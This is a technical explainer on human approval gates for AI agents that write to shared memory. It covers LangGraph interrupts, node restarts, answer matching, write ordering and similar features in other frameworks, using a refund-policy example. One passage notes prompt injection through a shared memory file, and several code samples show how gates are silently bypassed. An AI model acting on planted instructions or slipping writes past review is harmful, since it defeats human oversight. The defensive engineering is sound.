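# Human Approval Checkpoints Before AI Agents Write to Shared State

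## What an approval checkpoint is and what it protects

An approval checkpoint, or gate, is a point where an AI agent must stop until a person approves, edits or rejects its proposed action. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads material, calls tools such as a database query or an email function, and uses the results to choose its next step. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software that surrounds language models, states that most production systems have points at which a person can inspect a proposed action and stop it.

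An approval checkpoint can come before two kinds of action. Some actions take effect at once, such as sending an email. Others write to storage and take effect later, when a colleague or another run of the agent reads what was stored and acts on it.

### The refund example

Suppose a company uses an agent to answer support questions, and a customer asks for a refund 45 days after her purchase. The contract allows refunds for 30 days, but the agent misreads it as allowing them for 60. The agent drafts a reply promising the refund and proposes adding the note "Refund window: 60 days" to the support knowledge base.

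The reply is a draft, output that nobody else relies on yet. If it goes out, the company has made a wrong promise to one customer. The note is a candidate, a claim that the agent proposes to write to storage that others use. If the note is saved, the agent will find "60 days" when it looks up the refund window for another customer, and it will have no reason to check the contract again. It will then promise a refund that the contract doesn't allow to every customer who asks between day 31 and day 60, and a human colleague who trusts the knowledge base will make the same mistake. The note has become a shared judgment, a conclusion that others treat as settled. How much more harm it does than the bad reply depends on how many agent runs use it and how soon somebody corrects it.

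### Graphs, threads and stores

Many agent programs are structured as graphs. LangChain, which makes the agent framework LangGraph, describes such a graph as having three parts. The state is the data the program is working on. Nodes are functions that read the state, do some work and return an update to it. Edges determine which node runs next, either as a fixed choice or depending on the state. In the refund case, one node reads the contract and returns the finding "60 days", another drafts the reply, and a third saves the note.

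The thread state is the working data of one run or one conversation. Here it consists of the customer's question, the contract text, the finding and the draft reply. LangGraph stores this state under a thread ID. Later messages in the same conversation use the same ID, so the agent can use the earlier data when it handles them. A new ID starts with an empty state, so if the agent misreads the contract in one customer's thread, the error does not carry over to another customer's thread.

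LangGraph saves copies of the thread state as a graph runs and calls each copy a checkpoint. "Framework checkpoint" is a safer name because it avoids confusion with approval checkpoints. According to LangChain, a graph of two nodes in sequence produces four: an empty one, one that holds the user's input, and one after each node. With these copies, a run can restart after a crash or wait for a person, and a developer can replay it from an earlier point.

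LangChain uses checkpointers to save the state of a single thread. Knowledge that should outlast the conversation, such as user preferences and facts, goes in a store, where any thread can reach it. The data is saved as key-value pairs and sorted into namespaces that work much like folder paths.

The choice of namespace determines how many conversations an error can affect. In LangChain's scheme for agent memory, a namespace made from the user's ID gives each user a separate memory file, while one made from the agent's ID gives all conversations with that agent the same file to read and write. The 60-day note would mislead the agent in only one customer's future conversations if each user had a separate file, but in every customer's if they shared one. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes similar choices. Several agents can share one store under different permissions,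 so an organization-wide store might be read-only while each user's own store accepts writes.

LangChain uses the phrase "shared state" in two senses. In its guide to graphs, it means the thread state, which all the nodes of one graph share. In its guide to memory, it covers memory that one user can write and another can read. Only the memory sense corresponds to a shared store, meaning storage that other runs, agents or people read and act on.

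### Three kinds of write

An agent can write to its own thread state, to a shared store, or to an outside system such as an email service or a code repository.

| Write | In the refund case | Who may act on it |
|---|---|---|
| To thread state | The finding "60 days" and the draft reply | The same run, and later turns of the same conversation |
| To a shared store | The note "Refund window: 60 days" | Every later run and every colleague who reads the note |
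| To an outside system | The email to the customer, or a change to the billing code | The recipient, or whoever uses that system |

A write to a shared store or an outside system is a commit, meaning that it makes a proposal available to others or gives it an effect in the world. (Git, the version-control system, uses the word more narrowly. A Git commit on a private copy of the code reaches nobody until somebody pushes it to the common repository.) The two kinds of commit can overlap, since a common code repository is both an outside system and a place where colleagues look things up, but they differ in how easily they can be undone. A colleague can overwrite the note with "30 days" in a few seconds, though this does not change replies already based on it, and an email cannot be called back.

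Agent frameworks let developers require human approval before an agent changes shared state. LangChain lists writing a file and running a database command as typical actions that a person might want to review first. In an example from Langflow, another tool for building agents, an agent drafts Python code and can commit it to Git. The developer adds a pause after the drafting step so that a reviewer can approve the commit or send the draft back for revision.

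A gate covers only the commit it holds for review. If the company requires approval for changes to the knowledge base but not for email, a reviewer can reject the 60-day note while the agent emails the customer a promise based on the same misreading.

### A pause is itself a write

A LangGraph agent that pauses for approval has already written to a database, though people new to these frameworks often assume it has written nothing. When a node needs a person's answer, the framework saves the thread state so that the run can stop, free the machine and resume later. LangGraph has three settings for how often it saves during a run. Even the least frequent, which LangChain calls "exit", saves when a run stops for human input, so the words "60 days" are already in the database when a reviewer opens the request.

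The gate holds back the write to the knowledge base, which the second customer's conversation would read. The saved copy does not breach the gate, because it belongs to one thread and the second conversation does not load it.

The word "checkpoint" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, checkpoints are moments when an agent pauses for human feedback. Singapore's digital ministry used the word in much the same way in a framework for companies that deploy agents, which it launched in January 2026 with the announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to the outline in FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, companies should define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". In LangGraph, a checkpoint is a saved state, and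 a graph can save thousands of them in a day without anyone reviewing or approving one. Turning on checkpointing therefore doesn't mean that a person oversees the agent. An approval checkpoint in LangGraph does need these saved states, because the graph could not resume after the pause without one.

"Gate" can also mean an automatic check by ordinary code, which is how Anthropic uses the word when it draws a gate between two model calls. Such checks are useful, but they catch a different class of error than human approval does. LangChain's *How we built Agent Builder's memory system* (Chase, 2026) describes one that tests whether a memory file has the right format and, if it does not, returns the error to the model instead of committing the file. "Refund window: 60 days" would pass this test because its format is correct.

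Thread state also stays private only until developers let other runs read it, which they sometimes have good reason to do. LangChain explains how to give an agent a tool that searches past conversations, so that it can recall how it solved a similar problem, and how to widen that search from one user to a whole organization. With such a tool, a later run could find the 60-day conclusion in the first customer's saved thread, even though no reviewer approved it and no note exists. Saved threads that other runs can search are effectively a shared store, and an approval checkpoint on the knowledge base does not cover them.

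### What the reviewer can answer

A reviewer has three basic options. Approving the note writes it to the store as proposed, in this case with the error. Editing it lets the reviewer change "60" to "30" before the note is written. Rejecting it writes nothing, and the reviewer can attach a reason for the model to read.

LangChain's built-in approval component supports all three and adds a fourth, "respond", for tools meant for asking a person a question. Using "respond" to reject a write is a mistake because the model receives the reviewer's message as the result of a successful call, even though the tool never ran. If a reviewer typed "no, it's 30 days" into that field, the note would not be saved, but the agent might proceed as if it had been.

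Editing or rejecting a tool call doesn't by itself remove a wrong finding from the thread state. If the reviewer rejects the call without giving a reason, the finding "60 days" is still there, and the agent may well use it in the reply. If the reviewer gives the reason ("clause 4 says 30"), the agent is more likely to correct the reply too. Edits carry a similar risk, and LangChain advises reviewers to keep them small because a large change can lead the model to rethink its approach and call the tool again. In one mode of the component, the framework adds a line to inform the model that a reviewer replaced its call.

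### Where the practice comes from

Approval steps are much older than language models. Software for purchase orders and expense claims has long held a request until a manager approves it, and programmers routinely read one another's changes before merging them. Agent frameworks had to adapt this idea to programs whose steps are not fixed in advance.

LangGraph's early way to pause for approval was the breakpoint, which stops a graph before or after a particular node. LangChain lists "dynamic breakpoints" among its changelog entries for August and September 2024. The interrupt function followed in LangChain's post *Making it easier to build human-in-the-loop agents with interrupt* (December 14, 2024). It was modeled on Python's `input()`, which prints a question in a terminal, waits, and returns what the user types. `input()` ties up the running process and is of little use outside a command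 line or notebook. An interrupt saves the question with the thread state and releases the process, so somebody can answer months later and the run can continue on a different machine. Unlike `input()`, an interrupt makes LangGraph rerun the node from its first line on resuming, so it matters a good deal where the gate is placed. LangChain now recommends against fixed breakpoints for human review and keeps them for debugging.

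The 2024 announcement dealt mainly with actions, such as a call to an outside service. Requiring approval for memory writes has a somewhat different rationale. When several users share a memory, LangChain advises requiring human approval before the agent writes to sensitive paths, because of the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. One malicious user could plant such text in a file that the agent reads for everybody else. Chase gives the same reason for requiring explicit human approval of every edit an agent makes to its memory in Agent Builder, LangChain's product for people who do not program. Users can switch this requirement off in what the company calls "yolo mode".

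The refund note came from an honest misreading, and it can be harder to spot than a planted instruction, which may look out of place in a memory file. "Refund window: 60 days" looks like an ordinary entry, so a reviewer can catch the error only by comparing it with the contract. Agent Builder's reviewers often have an easier task because much of what their agents store concerns the user's own habits, such as preferring bullet points to paragraphs, which users can check without looking anything up. At the time of Chase's post, each agent also had its own memory, and none was shared across an organization.

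Some facts don't need a human reviewer. LangChain suggests keeping organization-wide policies in memory that the agent can read but not change, and having the company's own software fill it. A refund window would suit this approach. The company relies on approval gates for the rest, the things an agent learns while working that nobody wrote down in advance.

The checkpoint would keep the 60-day note out only if the pause comes before the write on every path to the store, including any tool or background job that can reach the same file. The reviewer also has to notice the error, which is hard when they see one plausible line of text and an approve button but not the contract.

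## How an interrupt pauses and resumes an agent graph

An interrupt stops the node it is in, and LangGraph runs that whole node again once the answer arrives. Most of the rules for writing an approval checkpoint in LangGraph follow from this behavior.

### From the call to the answer

Suppose the refund agent has misread the contract and proposed its 60-day note, and a node called `review_note` now has to ask a person about it. In outline, the code looks like this:

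```python
def review_note(state):
    approved = interrupt({
        "question": "Save this note?",
        "note": state["proposed_note"],
    })
    return {"approved": approved}

graph = builder.compile(checkpointer=checkpointer)
config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "ticket-4711"}}

paused = graph.invoke({"question": customer_question}, config)
show_to_reviewer(paused["__interrupt__"])

# Hours later, perhaps on another machine:
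graph.invoke(Command(resume=False), config)
```

A later node, `save_note`, writes the note to the knowledge base only if `approved` is true.

According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, a graph needs a checkpointer and a thread ID before it can pause, and the payload, which is whatever the developer passes to `interrupt`, must be convertible to JSON. This rules out functions but allows text, numbers and lists. Here the payload is the question and the note.

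When `review_note` calls `interrupt`, the call raises a special exception that ends `review_note`. LangGraph's runtime catches the exception, saves the thread state under the ID `ticket-4711`, and returns the payload to the program that started the run. That program must then show a reviewer the question, through a web page or a chat message, and collect the answer.

The run is then stored as data and can wait indefinitely, as long as the checkpointer preserves that data. Many of LangChain's examples use `InMemorySaver`, which keeps everything in the Python process's memory, so restarting the server erases every pending request. A production system needs a checkpointer that writes to a database.

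The program delivers the reviewer's answer by calling the graph again with `Command(resume=...)` in place of the usual input. `interrupt` then returns the value inside `Command`, so in the sketch `approved` is `False` and the note stays out of the knowledge base. The second call must use the same thread ID as the first, or the answer won't reach the waiting run.

By default, LangGraph accepts any JSON value as an answer without checking it. This is risky because Python counts any non-empty text as true. If a web form sends the word "no" where the program expects `False`, a node that tests `if approved` will save the note. From version 1.2.12, developers can pass a `response_schema` that describes the expected answer, for example a class with a yes-or-no field. LangGraph then raises an error for an answer that doesn't fit, and the program can send a corrected one to the same thread. The check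 works only for schemas written as Python types. According to LangChain, LangGraph passes a plain JSON Schema dictionary to the client but does not validate the answer against it.

### What LangGraph stores along the way

LangGraph works in super-steps. A super-step is one round in which it runs every node that is due, in parallel if there are several. LangChain's *Checkpointers* describes two database tables behind this. One receives a copy of the thread state for each super-step. The other receives the output of each node as it finishes, plus special entries such as interrupts. If a reviewer rejects the refund note, the thread's storage changes like this:

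| Moment | What storage holds for the thread |
|---|---|
| `review_note` is about to start | A framework checkpoint with the finding "60 days", the draft reply and the proposed note |
| The node has called `interrupt` | The same checkpoint, plus the question for the reviewer |
| The program has sent the answer | The same, plus the answer |
| `review_note` has returned | The same, plus the node's update, `approved: False` |
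| The super-step has ended | A new framework checkpoint that includes `approved: False` |

LangGraph stores the answer before running the node again, according to aldenwangexis, a blogger who read the framework's source code. This is consistent with the fact that a node can pause for several questions in a row, since LangGraph has to keep the earlier answers through each new pause.

A node updates the thread state only when it returns. An interrupted node has not returned, so it adds nothing to the state, and its local variables are lost. If `review_note` had looked up clause 4 of the contract before the interrupt, the clause would survive the pause only if the node had put it in the payload. To keep such a result for the rest of the run, a developer has to produce it in an earlier node.

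Parallel branches that have already finished keep their results. If one branch fetches the customer's order history while `review_note` sends its question, LangGraph writes the order history to storage as soon as the fetching node finishes. LangChain states that if another node in the same super-step then fails, LangGraph does not rerun the finished node on resuming. That statement is about failures, but it is fairly safe to infer that the same holds for interrupts, because an interrupt also ends a node with an exception, and aldenwangexis found that LangGraph saves these pending results when it pauses.

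The order history enters the next full checkpoint only when the super-step ends, and the super-step can't end until `review_note` gets the reviewer's answer. Any node that follows the order lookup therefore has to wait too, but if the parallel branch sends an email, it goes out immediately.

### The node starts again from its first line

When a paused graph resumes, the node that called `interrupt` restarts from the beginning, but nodes that finished before the pause don't run again. LangChain's current documentation states the restart rule explicitly, and its original announcement gave the same rule. An older version of the documentation, from August 2025, describes a paused workflow as "continuing from where it left off", which is true of the graph but not of the node that called `interrupt`. Some tutorials make the same mistake, saying that execution resumes on the line after the call.

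A Python function that has raised an exception cannot continue from the middle. LangGraph has saved the thread state but not the function's position or variables, so it can only call the function again from the start. This time, `interrupt` returns the stored answer instead of raising the exception.

Everything above the `interrupt` line therefore runs twice. If `review_note` first adds "approval requested" to an audit log, the log will show two requests for one note. With three questions in the node, the log would show four requests, because the node runs once at the start and once after each answer.

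LangChain advises making any action above the `interrupt` line idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a record's status to "pending approval" is idempotent, but adding a line to a log is not, because each repeat adds another line. The simpler remedy is to move the action below the `interrupt` line or into a separate node. LangChain warns that even then, if the node crashes after writing but before returning, a retry can repeat the write. It suggests having the external system discard duplicates.

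If a node calls the model before it interrupts, the reviewer's approval can end up applying to text that nobody has seen. Suppose `review_note` asks the model to word the note and then shows it to the reviewer, who reads "Refund window: 30 days" and approves it. LangGraph restarts the node, the model words the note again, and the stored approval now applies to the new wording. Often the new wording will be much the same, but nothing guarantees it. Having an earlier node write the draft avoids this, because its output is in the saved thread state and the restart doesn't change it.

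When splitting a node is awkward, a developer can instead wrap single operations inside it as LangGraph "tasks", which LangChain recommends for nodes that do several things. On resuming, LangGraph reads a finished task's result from storage instead of running the task again. A task that started but didn't finish does run again, so LangChain still advises making writes idempotent.

The restart is easy to overlook when the interrupt is inside a tool, because it can repeat actions that don't appear in that tool's code. LangChain gives the example of a `send_email` tool that pauses for approval before sending anything, so approval is required wherever the graph uses the tool. In the example, one node runs all the model's tool calls in sequence. If the model calls a tool that opens a support ticket and then calls `send_email`, the node opens the ticket and pauses before sending the email. When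 the reviewer answers, the node starts over and opens a second ticket.

A node can also call another graph, known as a subgraph. If an interrupt pauses the subgraph, resuming restarts both the subgraph node where the interrupt occurred and the parent node that called the subgraph.

### How answers find their questions

When a node calls `interrupt` more than once, LangGraph keeps the answers in a list and matches them to the calls in the order the node reaches them, regardless of how the questions are worded. LangChain therefore tells developers to keep the calls in the same order every time and never to skip one on a condition.

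Skipping an interrupt can have serious consequences. Suppose a single node handles both the note and the reply to the customer. It pauses for approval of the note only if the knowledge base has no entry on refunds, but it always pauses for approval of the reply.

1. The knowledge base has no entry, so the node asks about the note. The reviewer approves it.
2. The node restarts, receives the approval for the note, and asks about the reply.
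3. The reviewer rejects the reply. In the meantime a colleague has added a refund entry to the knowledge base.
4. The node restarts, finds the entry and skips the question about the note. The question about the reply now comes first, so it receives the first answer in the list, which is "approve".

The agent sends the reply that the reviewer rejected. The reviewer's screen showed the right question both times, and both answers reached LangGraph correctly.

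A loop that asks "Approve this?" for each item in a list has the same weakness if the list can change between runs. If the first item disappears, each remaining item gets the answer meant for the one before it. Similarly, if a software update adds a question at the top of a node while a run is waiting, the old answer will go to the new question when the run resumes.

LangGraph keeps a separate list of answers for each node and gives each pending interrupt an ID, so questions from parallel nodes don't get mixed up in this way. When several interrupts are open, the program sends back a mapping from IDs to answers. Strands Agents, another agent framework, uses IDs for all its interrupts, although it also runs the tool again when it resumes. In LangGraph, it is safest to ask one question per node.

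### Loops that replay earlier rounds

Reviewers sometimes send a draft back, and the natural way to program this is a loop that writes the note, shows it, and repeats until the reviewer accepts. Inside a single LangGraph node, each answer restarts the function, so the loop starts over from the first round. According to LangChain, the first resume replays one round, the second replays two, and so on.

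If the reviewer accepts on the nth attempt, the model call at the top of the loop will have run n(n + 3)/2 times, or 9 times for three attempts and 65 for ten. This growth is quadratic by LangChain's own count, although LangChain calls it exponential. The extra calls may be tolerable for short loops. The larger problem is that the model writes new text in every replayed round, while the reviewer's stored comments refer to the old text. The final acceptance also attaches to a draft that the model wrote after the reviewer had answered.

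LangChain's recommended pattern moves the loop out of the node. The node calls the interrupt once and returns. If the answer isn't usable, a conditional edge sends the run back to the same node with a new question in the thread state. Code before the interrupt runs twice per attempt, or 20 times for ten attempts. If drafting has its own node, the model runs exactly once per attempt.

### Error handling that swallows the pause

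Because an interrupt is an exception, code meant to catch errors can catch it by accident. Programmers often wrap risky operations in a try/except block so that a failed network call doesn't bring down the program. Here is what can happen if the question is inside one:

```python
def review_and_save(state):
    try:
        if not interrupt("Save this note?"):
            return {"approved": False}
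    except Exception as error:
        log(error)
    save_to_knowledge_base(state["proposed_note"])
    return {"approved": True}
```

The call to `interrupt` raises its exception, the `except` block catches and logs it, and the next line saves the note. The exception never reaches LangGraph, so the graph doesn't pause and no reviewer sees the question. The only trace is an odd log entry. LangChain advises keeping `interrupt` calls away from error-prone code, or catching only specific exceptions such as a network error.

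The damage depends on how the rest of the node is written. If the node saves the note only after receiving an explicit "yes", a swallowed pause means nothing is saved, and someone will eventually notice. The code above saves the note unless it receives a "no", so a missing answer has the same effect as approval.

### Why breakpoints are now for debugging

In many older tutorials, developers pause a graph by naming a node in `interrupt_before` or `interrupt_after`, often the node that runs the agent's tools. LangChain calls these static interrupts because the developer fixes the stopping point in advance, and calls `interrupt` dynamic because code can call it conditionally. As late as August 2025, LangChain presented both as ways to pause for human input.

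LangChain's advice to keep static interrupts to debugging makes sense because they pause the run without passing a question to the reviewer or an answer back to the graph. The program resumes the run by calling the graph with `None` as its input. A reviewer who wants to reject the note needs another route, such as having the program edit the saved thread state or abandon the run.

Static interrupts also stop the graph every time it reaches the named node, whatever the node is about to do. A breakpoint before the tools node would delay a search of the contract as well as a write to the knowledge base. Developers can also set these breakpoints separately for each call to the graph, as LangChain shows. If one of three programs that use the refund agent then leaves out the breakpoint parameter, runs started by that program don't pause. An `interrupt` inside the node is part of the node's code,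 so it applies whichever program starts the run.

Static interrupts have one advantage for review. When a graph stops before a node, none of that node's code has run, so resuming repeats nothing. Putting `interrupt` in a node that does nothing else gives the same benefit, and the call can still send the reviewer a question and return the answer.

### How other systems handle the wait

Apache Burr, an open-source framework for building agents as graphs of "actions", can stop before a node for approval and then pass the person's decision to that node. The program calls `run` with `halt_before=["human_step"]`, and Burr stops when that action is next, without starting it. The program shows the draft to a person and calls `run` again with the decision as an input, which the action declares as a parameter. The calling program has to request the stop. If it doesn't, the run reaches an action whose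 input is missing, and Burr's documentation doesn't define the result.

OpenAI's Agents SDK pauses at the tool call. A developer sets `needs_approval` on a tool, either to require approval every time or to use a function that decides based on the arguments. One example from OpenAI requires approval only for emails with "refund" in the subject line. The SDK checks this before running the tool's code, so none of that code has run when the reviewer decides. An approval normally covers one specific call. If the program records it with `always_approve=True`, it covers every later call to that tool in the same run, and the refund agent could save any number of further notes without asking. Reviewers can also answer some requests and leave others open. The approved calls still run, so a reply to the customer might be sent while the related note awaits approval.

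The SDK does not save a paused run automatically, so the application has to convert the run to text and store it in a file or database. OpenAI warns that this text includes the application's context data, so any password or key in that data is stored too.

In Microsoft's Agent Framework, one function calls `request_info` and finishes, and the framework later passes the reviewer's answer and the original request to a separate response handler. This avoids the rerunning of code that LangGraph developers have to guard against. However, developers used to LangGraph might put a write on the line after `request_info`, where it would run without waiting for the reviewer, because the answer goes to the response handler.

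The framework saves a checkpoint, including any open requests, at the end of each superstep. According to Microsoft, it issues those requests again when a program restores the checkpoint. The program can't supply an answer during the restore and must wait for the request to reappear before responding. The parts of a workflow, which Microsoft calls executors, must save their internal data explicitly. Microsoft provides functions for this, but if a developer forgets to include a counter or list, it will be missing after a restore into a new process.

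Temporal is a system for long-running programs that have to survive crashes. It isn't an agent framework, but some developers run agents on it. In a Temporal program, a workflow contains the logic, and activities do the outside work, such as calling a model or sending an email. Temporal records each step in an Event History. After a crash, it runs the workflow code again from the beginning, as LangGraph does with a node. But when the code reaches an activity that has already finished, Temporal supplies the recorded result instead of performing the activity again, as its *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains. The log entry or the model's draft from before the crash would stay as it was.

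Temporal also compares the rerun with the recorded history. In one of its examples, a workflow draws a random number and sleeps for four hours if the number is 50 or more. It draws 84 the first time and 14 on the rerun, so it skips the sleep, no longer matches the history, and cannot continue. Temporal keeps retrying until somebody fixes the code. This is inconvenient, but better than LangGraph's matching of answers by position, which can silently apply an approval to the wrong question if the order changes.

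| System | What it saves | Where execution restarts | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Thread state, open questions and answers | First line of the node that asked | The run waits indefinitely |
| Apache Burr | The application's state, if the developer adds a persister | The start of the human step, which has not yet run | The run stays stopped until the program calls it again |
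| OpenAI Agents SDK | The run state, which the application must store | The tool call that needed approval | The call stays pending |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Executor state, messages and open requests | A separate response handler | The request stays open and reappears after a restore |
| Temporal | A history of events and activity results | After a crash, the start of the workflow, with recorded results filled in | The developer can set a time limit |

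### Requests that nobody answers

In four of these systems, a request blocks the write until someone responds. This is the safe outcome for the 60-day note, but the customer may be waiting for a reply that the same run would have sent. The agent's code may also change before anyone responds. OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with any approval that may stay pending for a while, so that the application can load the paused run with the matching version of the agent.

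Temporal has a built-in timer for the wait, and the timer survives crashes. In the sample program from Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, the reviewer has five minutes by default to respond. If no response arrives in that time, the program ends with a timeout result and doesn't carry out the action. The program also gives each request an ID and ignores any decision with a different ID, so that a late answer to an older request isn't applied to the current one.

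LangGraph developers who want approval requests to expire have to build this separately. One way is to schedule a job that finds threads that have waited more than a day and resumes each with a rejection. The job should send an explicit `False`, because a node that treats a missing or unexpected answer as approval could otherwise save the note.

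## Where the pause must sit relative to the write

An interrupt holds back only the code that has not run when the graph stops. If the refund agent saves its 60-day note and then asks for approval, other conversations can read the note before the reviewer decides. Developers can arrange the same work in four ways, and each allows something different to happen without approval.

| Layout | Order of steps | What can get through |
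|---|---|---|
| Write, then pause | Save the note, ask, delete it after a rejection | The unapproved note, for as long as the reviewer takes |
| One node for everything | Draft, ask and save in a single node | Text that the reviewer never saw |
| Separate nodes | Draft, ask and save in three nodes | Writes from any other node |
| Pause inside the tool | The tool that saves notes asks first | Writes that don't use the tool |

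### Writing first and asking afterwards

```python
def save_and_review(state, runtime):
    note_id = str(uuid.uuid4())          # a new random ID
    runtime.store.put(("kb", "refunds"), note_id,
                      {"text": state["proposed_note"]})
    if not interrupt({"question": "Keep this note?",
                      "note": state["proposed_note"]}):
        runtime.store.delete(("kb", "refunds"), note_id)
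    return {}
```

LangGraph adds a node's returned update to the thread state only after the node has finished, but this write to the store doesn't wait for the node to return. In a version of the source code that LangChain has published, `put` passes the write directly to a method called `batch`, which carries it out. The note is therefore available to the next customer's conversation before the code reaches `interrupt`.

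Some stores briefly delay writes. LangChain's *batch* module has a class that groups operations in a background task. In the forum post *LangGraph Store batch() semantics*, a developer connecting LangGraph to the Aerospike database applies writes in order in the synchronous version but holds them until the end of the batch in the asynchronous one. Neither delay depends on the reviewer's answer. If the approval request waits four hours and the agent handles five refund questions an hour, the agent could use the note in 20 conversations before the reviewer rejects it.

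Rejecting the note may not even remove it. When the reviewer answers, the node restarts, creates a second random ID and saves a second copy. The `delete` call removes the second copy and leaves the first in the knowledge base. The example in LangChain's *Stores* gives each memory a new random ID, so a developer could easily make this mistake.

A fixed key such as `"window"` avoids the duplicate, but `put` overwrites whatever is stored under that key. If the knowledge base already had a correct 30-day entry, the agent would replace it, and a rejection would then delete the replacement without restoring the original.

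Writing before approval is safe when the destination is a waiting area whose contents nobody treats as settled, such as a pull request or a namespace for pending notes. LangGraph searches match namespaces by prefix, so a search of `("kb",)` also returns everything under `("kb", "pending")`. Pending notes should therefore go under a separate top-level name.

LangChain also covers the case where approval happens in an outside system. One node submits the job and saves its ID, and a separate node pauses. When the graph resumes, it should check the job's status in that system and pause again if the decision is still pending. The input that resumes the graph therefore shows only that the operator has returned.

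### Drafting, asking and saving in one node

```python
def write_note(state, runtime):
    note = model.invoke(note_prompt(state["contract"]))
    if interrupt({"note": note}) == "approve":
        runtime.store.put(("kb", "refunds"), "window", {"text": note})
    return {}
```

Here nothing reaches the store before the reviewer answers. But the node restarts when the run resumes, so the model drafts the note again, and the last step saves the second draft, which the reviewer hasn't seen.

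*LangGraph HITL*, by a developer writing as anton, shows the problem with a small betting agent ("HITL" stands for "human in the loop"). The agent compares simulated scores for two footballers and asks the user to confirm a bet. In the first run, Messi leads 4 to 2, and the user approves a bet on him. When the node restarts, it draws new scores, Ronaldo leads 5 to 1, and the node recommends Ronaldo with the user's confirmation attached. Each score is a random whole number from 1 to 5 and ties go to Ronaldo, so the agent picks Messi 40% of the time. Two runs therefore disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), so nearly half of all approvals would be attached to a player the user did not approve.

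In this layout, even a perfect reviewer doesn't lower the error rate among saved notes, because the node drafts each note again after she approves it. Suppose the model misreads the contract at random in 10% of calls. Out of 100 proposals, the reviewer rejects the 10 wrong notes and approves the 90 correct ones. The node then redrafts those 90, and about 9 come out wrong. That is 10% of the saved notes, the same rate as with no reviewer.

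This assumes that the two calls err independently, which is often untrue. If the contract is worded so badly that the model misreads it every time, the reviewer sees the error and rejects it, but the gate fails on intermittent errors.

The remedy is to save the draft before the pause and reuse it, as Temporal does with the results of finished activities. Code that decides what to do must still reach the same decision on every run. Vanlightly (2025), in a series on programs that recover by rerunning their code, describes a function that charges a card at a 10% discount if a promotion is running and at full price otherwise. If the promotion ends between the first run and the rerun, the function takes the other branch and charges the customer twice.

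LangGraph's tasks are meant to store such results inside a node. anton found that this worked on his own machine but not after he deployed the graph to LangGraph's API server, where the task ran again without any error message. He concluded from the source code that the server supplies its checkpointer when the run starts, while the code that looks up finished tasks uses the one set when the graph was compiled. He reported this as a bug, which LangChain may have since fixed, but a developer who relies on tasks should still test them on the server that will run the agent. anton recommends using separate nodes.

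### Drafting, reviewing and committing in separate nodes

```python
def draft(state):
    return {"note": model.invoke(note_prompt(state["contract"]))}

def review(state):
    answer = interrupt({"note": state["note"],
                        "source": state["contract"]})
    if answer["action"] == "approve":
        return {"approved_note": state["note"]}
    if answer["action"] == "edit":
        return {"approved_note": answer["text"]}
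    return {"approved_note": None, "reason": answer.get("reason")}

def commit(state, runtime):
    runtime.store.put(("kb", "refunds"), "window",
                      {"text": state["approved_note"]})
    return {}

# draft  -> review
# review -> commit   if approved_note is set
# review -> end      otherwise
```

The run begins the same way whatever the reviewer decides. `draft` finishes, and LangGraph saves "Refund window: 60 days" in a framework checkpoint. `review` then sends the note and the contract to the reviewer and stops. When the answer arrives, `review` restarts and reads the same note from the saved state, so the model doesn't write a new one. If the knowledge base had no refund entry before, the three answers lead to these results:

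| Answer | `note` | `approved_note` | Does `commit` run? | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60 days | 60 days | Yes | "Refund window: 60 days" |
| Edit to 30 | 60 days | 30 days | Yes | "Refund window: 30 days" |
| Reject | 60 days | Empty | No | No refund entry |

Approving the draft saves a wrong note, but it is the note the reviewer saw. After the edit, `note` still contains the wrong draft, so a later node that writes the reply to the customer should read `approved_note` instead. After a rejection, the developer can send the run back to `draft` with the reviewer's reason rather than ending it.

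The rejection branch has to empty `approved_note` because, as LangChain explains, new input on an existing thread does not clear its state. Otherwise, if the reviewer had approved a different note earlier in the conversation, that note would still be in `approved_note`, and the rejection would send the run to `commit` with the old note.

Replaying a run from an earlier framework checkpoint carries a similar risk, because LangGraph reruns every node after that point. If a developer starts from the checkpoint before `review`, the graph pauses for approval again. If she starts from the checkpoint after it, the approval is already in the state and `commit` runs without pausing. A developer debugging last month's run could overwrite a newer refund entry this way, so replays should use a test store.

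Apache Burr's documentation uses the same arrangement, with one action for the agent's draft, one for the human step and one for the result. Separating the steps doesn't prevent other writes to the store in either framework. LangGraph gives any node access to the store through the `Runtime` object, so a developer who later adds a "save useful facts" line to `draft` would let the agent write to the store without review.

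### Putting the pause inside the tool

In this layout, the tool that saves notes calls `interrupt` before it writes. Any agent or node that uses the tool has to wait for approval, including ones that other teams build later. If the review step is a separate node, each new graph needs its own, and somebody can forget to add it.

If the model call and the tool call are in different nodes, as they are in most agent loops, the approved text stays the same on resuming because the model's request, including the text of the note, is in the saved thread state. If one node makes both calls, restarting the node produces a new draft.

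A tool can also show the reviewer less, because by default it receives only its arguments. For the refund note, that is one line of text. The developer can add a required argument for the source passage, but the model fills that in too and may quote the wrong clause. It is safer for the tool to fetch the contract itself, above the `interrupt` line, where reading it twice does no harm.

The two arrangements work well together. A review node can show the full context and record the decision, and the tool can block the write unless it finds an approval for that exact write.

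### When several workers propose at once

Suppose the company has three workers look into refunds in parallel. One reads the contract and proposes "60 days", one reads the billing code and proposes "30 days", and one reads old support tickets and also proposes "30 days".

With one gate per worker, each worker sends its own approval request. A reviewer who opens the first request sees a 60-day note with a contract attached and may well approve it. A colleague approves the 30-day note from the billing worker. If both notes are written under the same key, the knowledge base keeps whichever arrives last, and neither reviewer has seen the conflict.

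A batch review shows all three proposals on one screen, so the reviewer can see that they disagree and has a reason to open the contract. She chooses one text per key, and a single commit node writes it. The drawback is that everyone waits for the slowest worker.

LangGraph has no built-in step for merging requests for human input, a problem Louis describes in *Best Pattern for “Batch” Human Review with Multiple LangGraph Workers?* on LangChain's forum. His workers request missing evidence from people, and several often request the same item. If each worker interrupts, the graph stops before it can merge the questions. If the workers instead return their questions to an orchestrator that interrupts once, LangGraph treats the workers as finished and they lose their place. His first workaround was to have each worker return a copy of its state, which the orchestrator passed back after the review.

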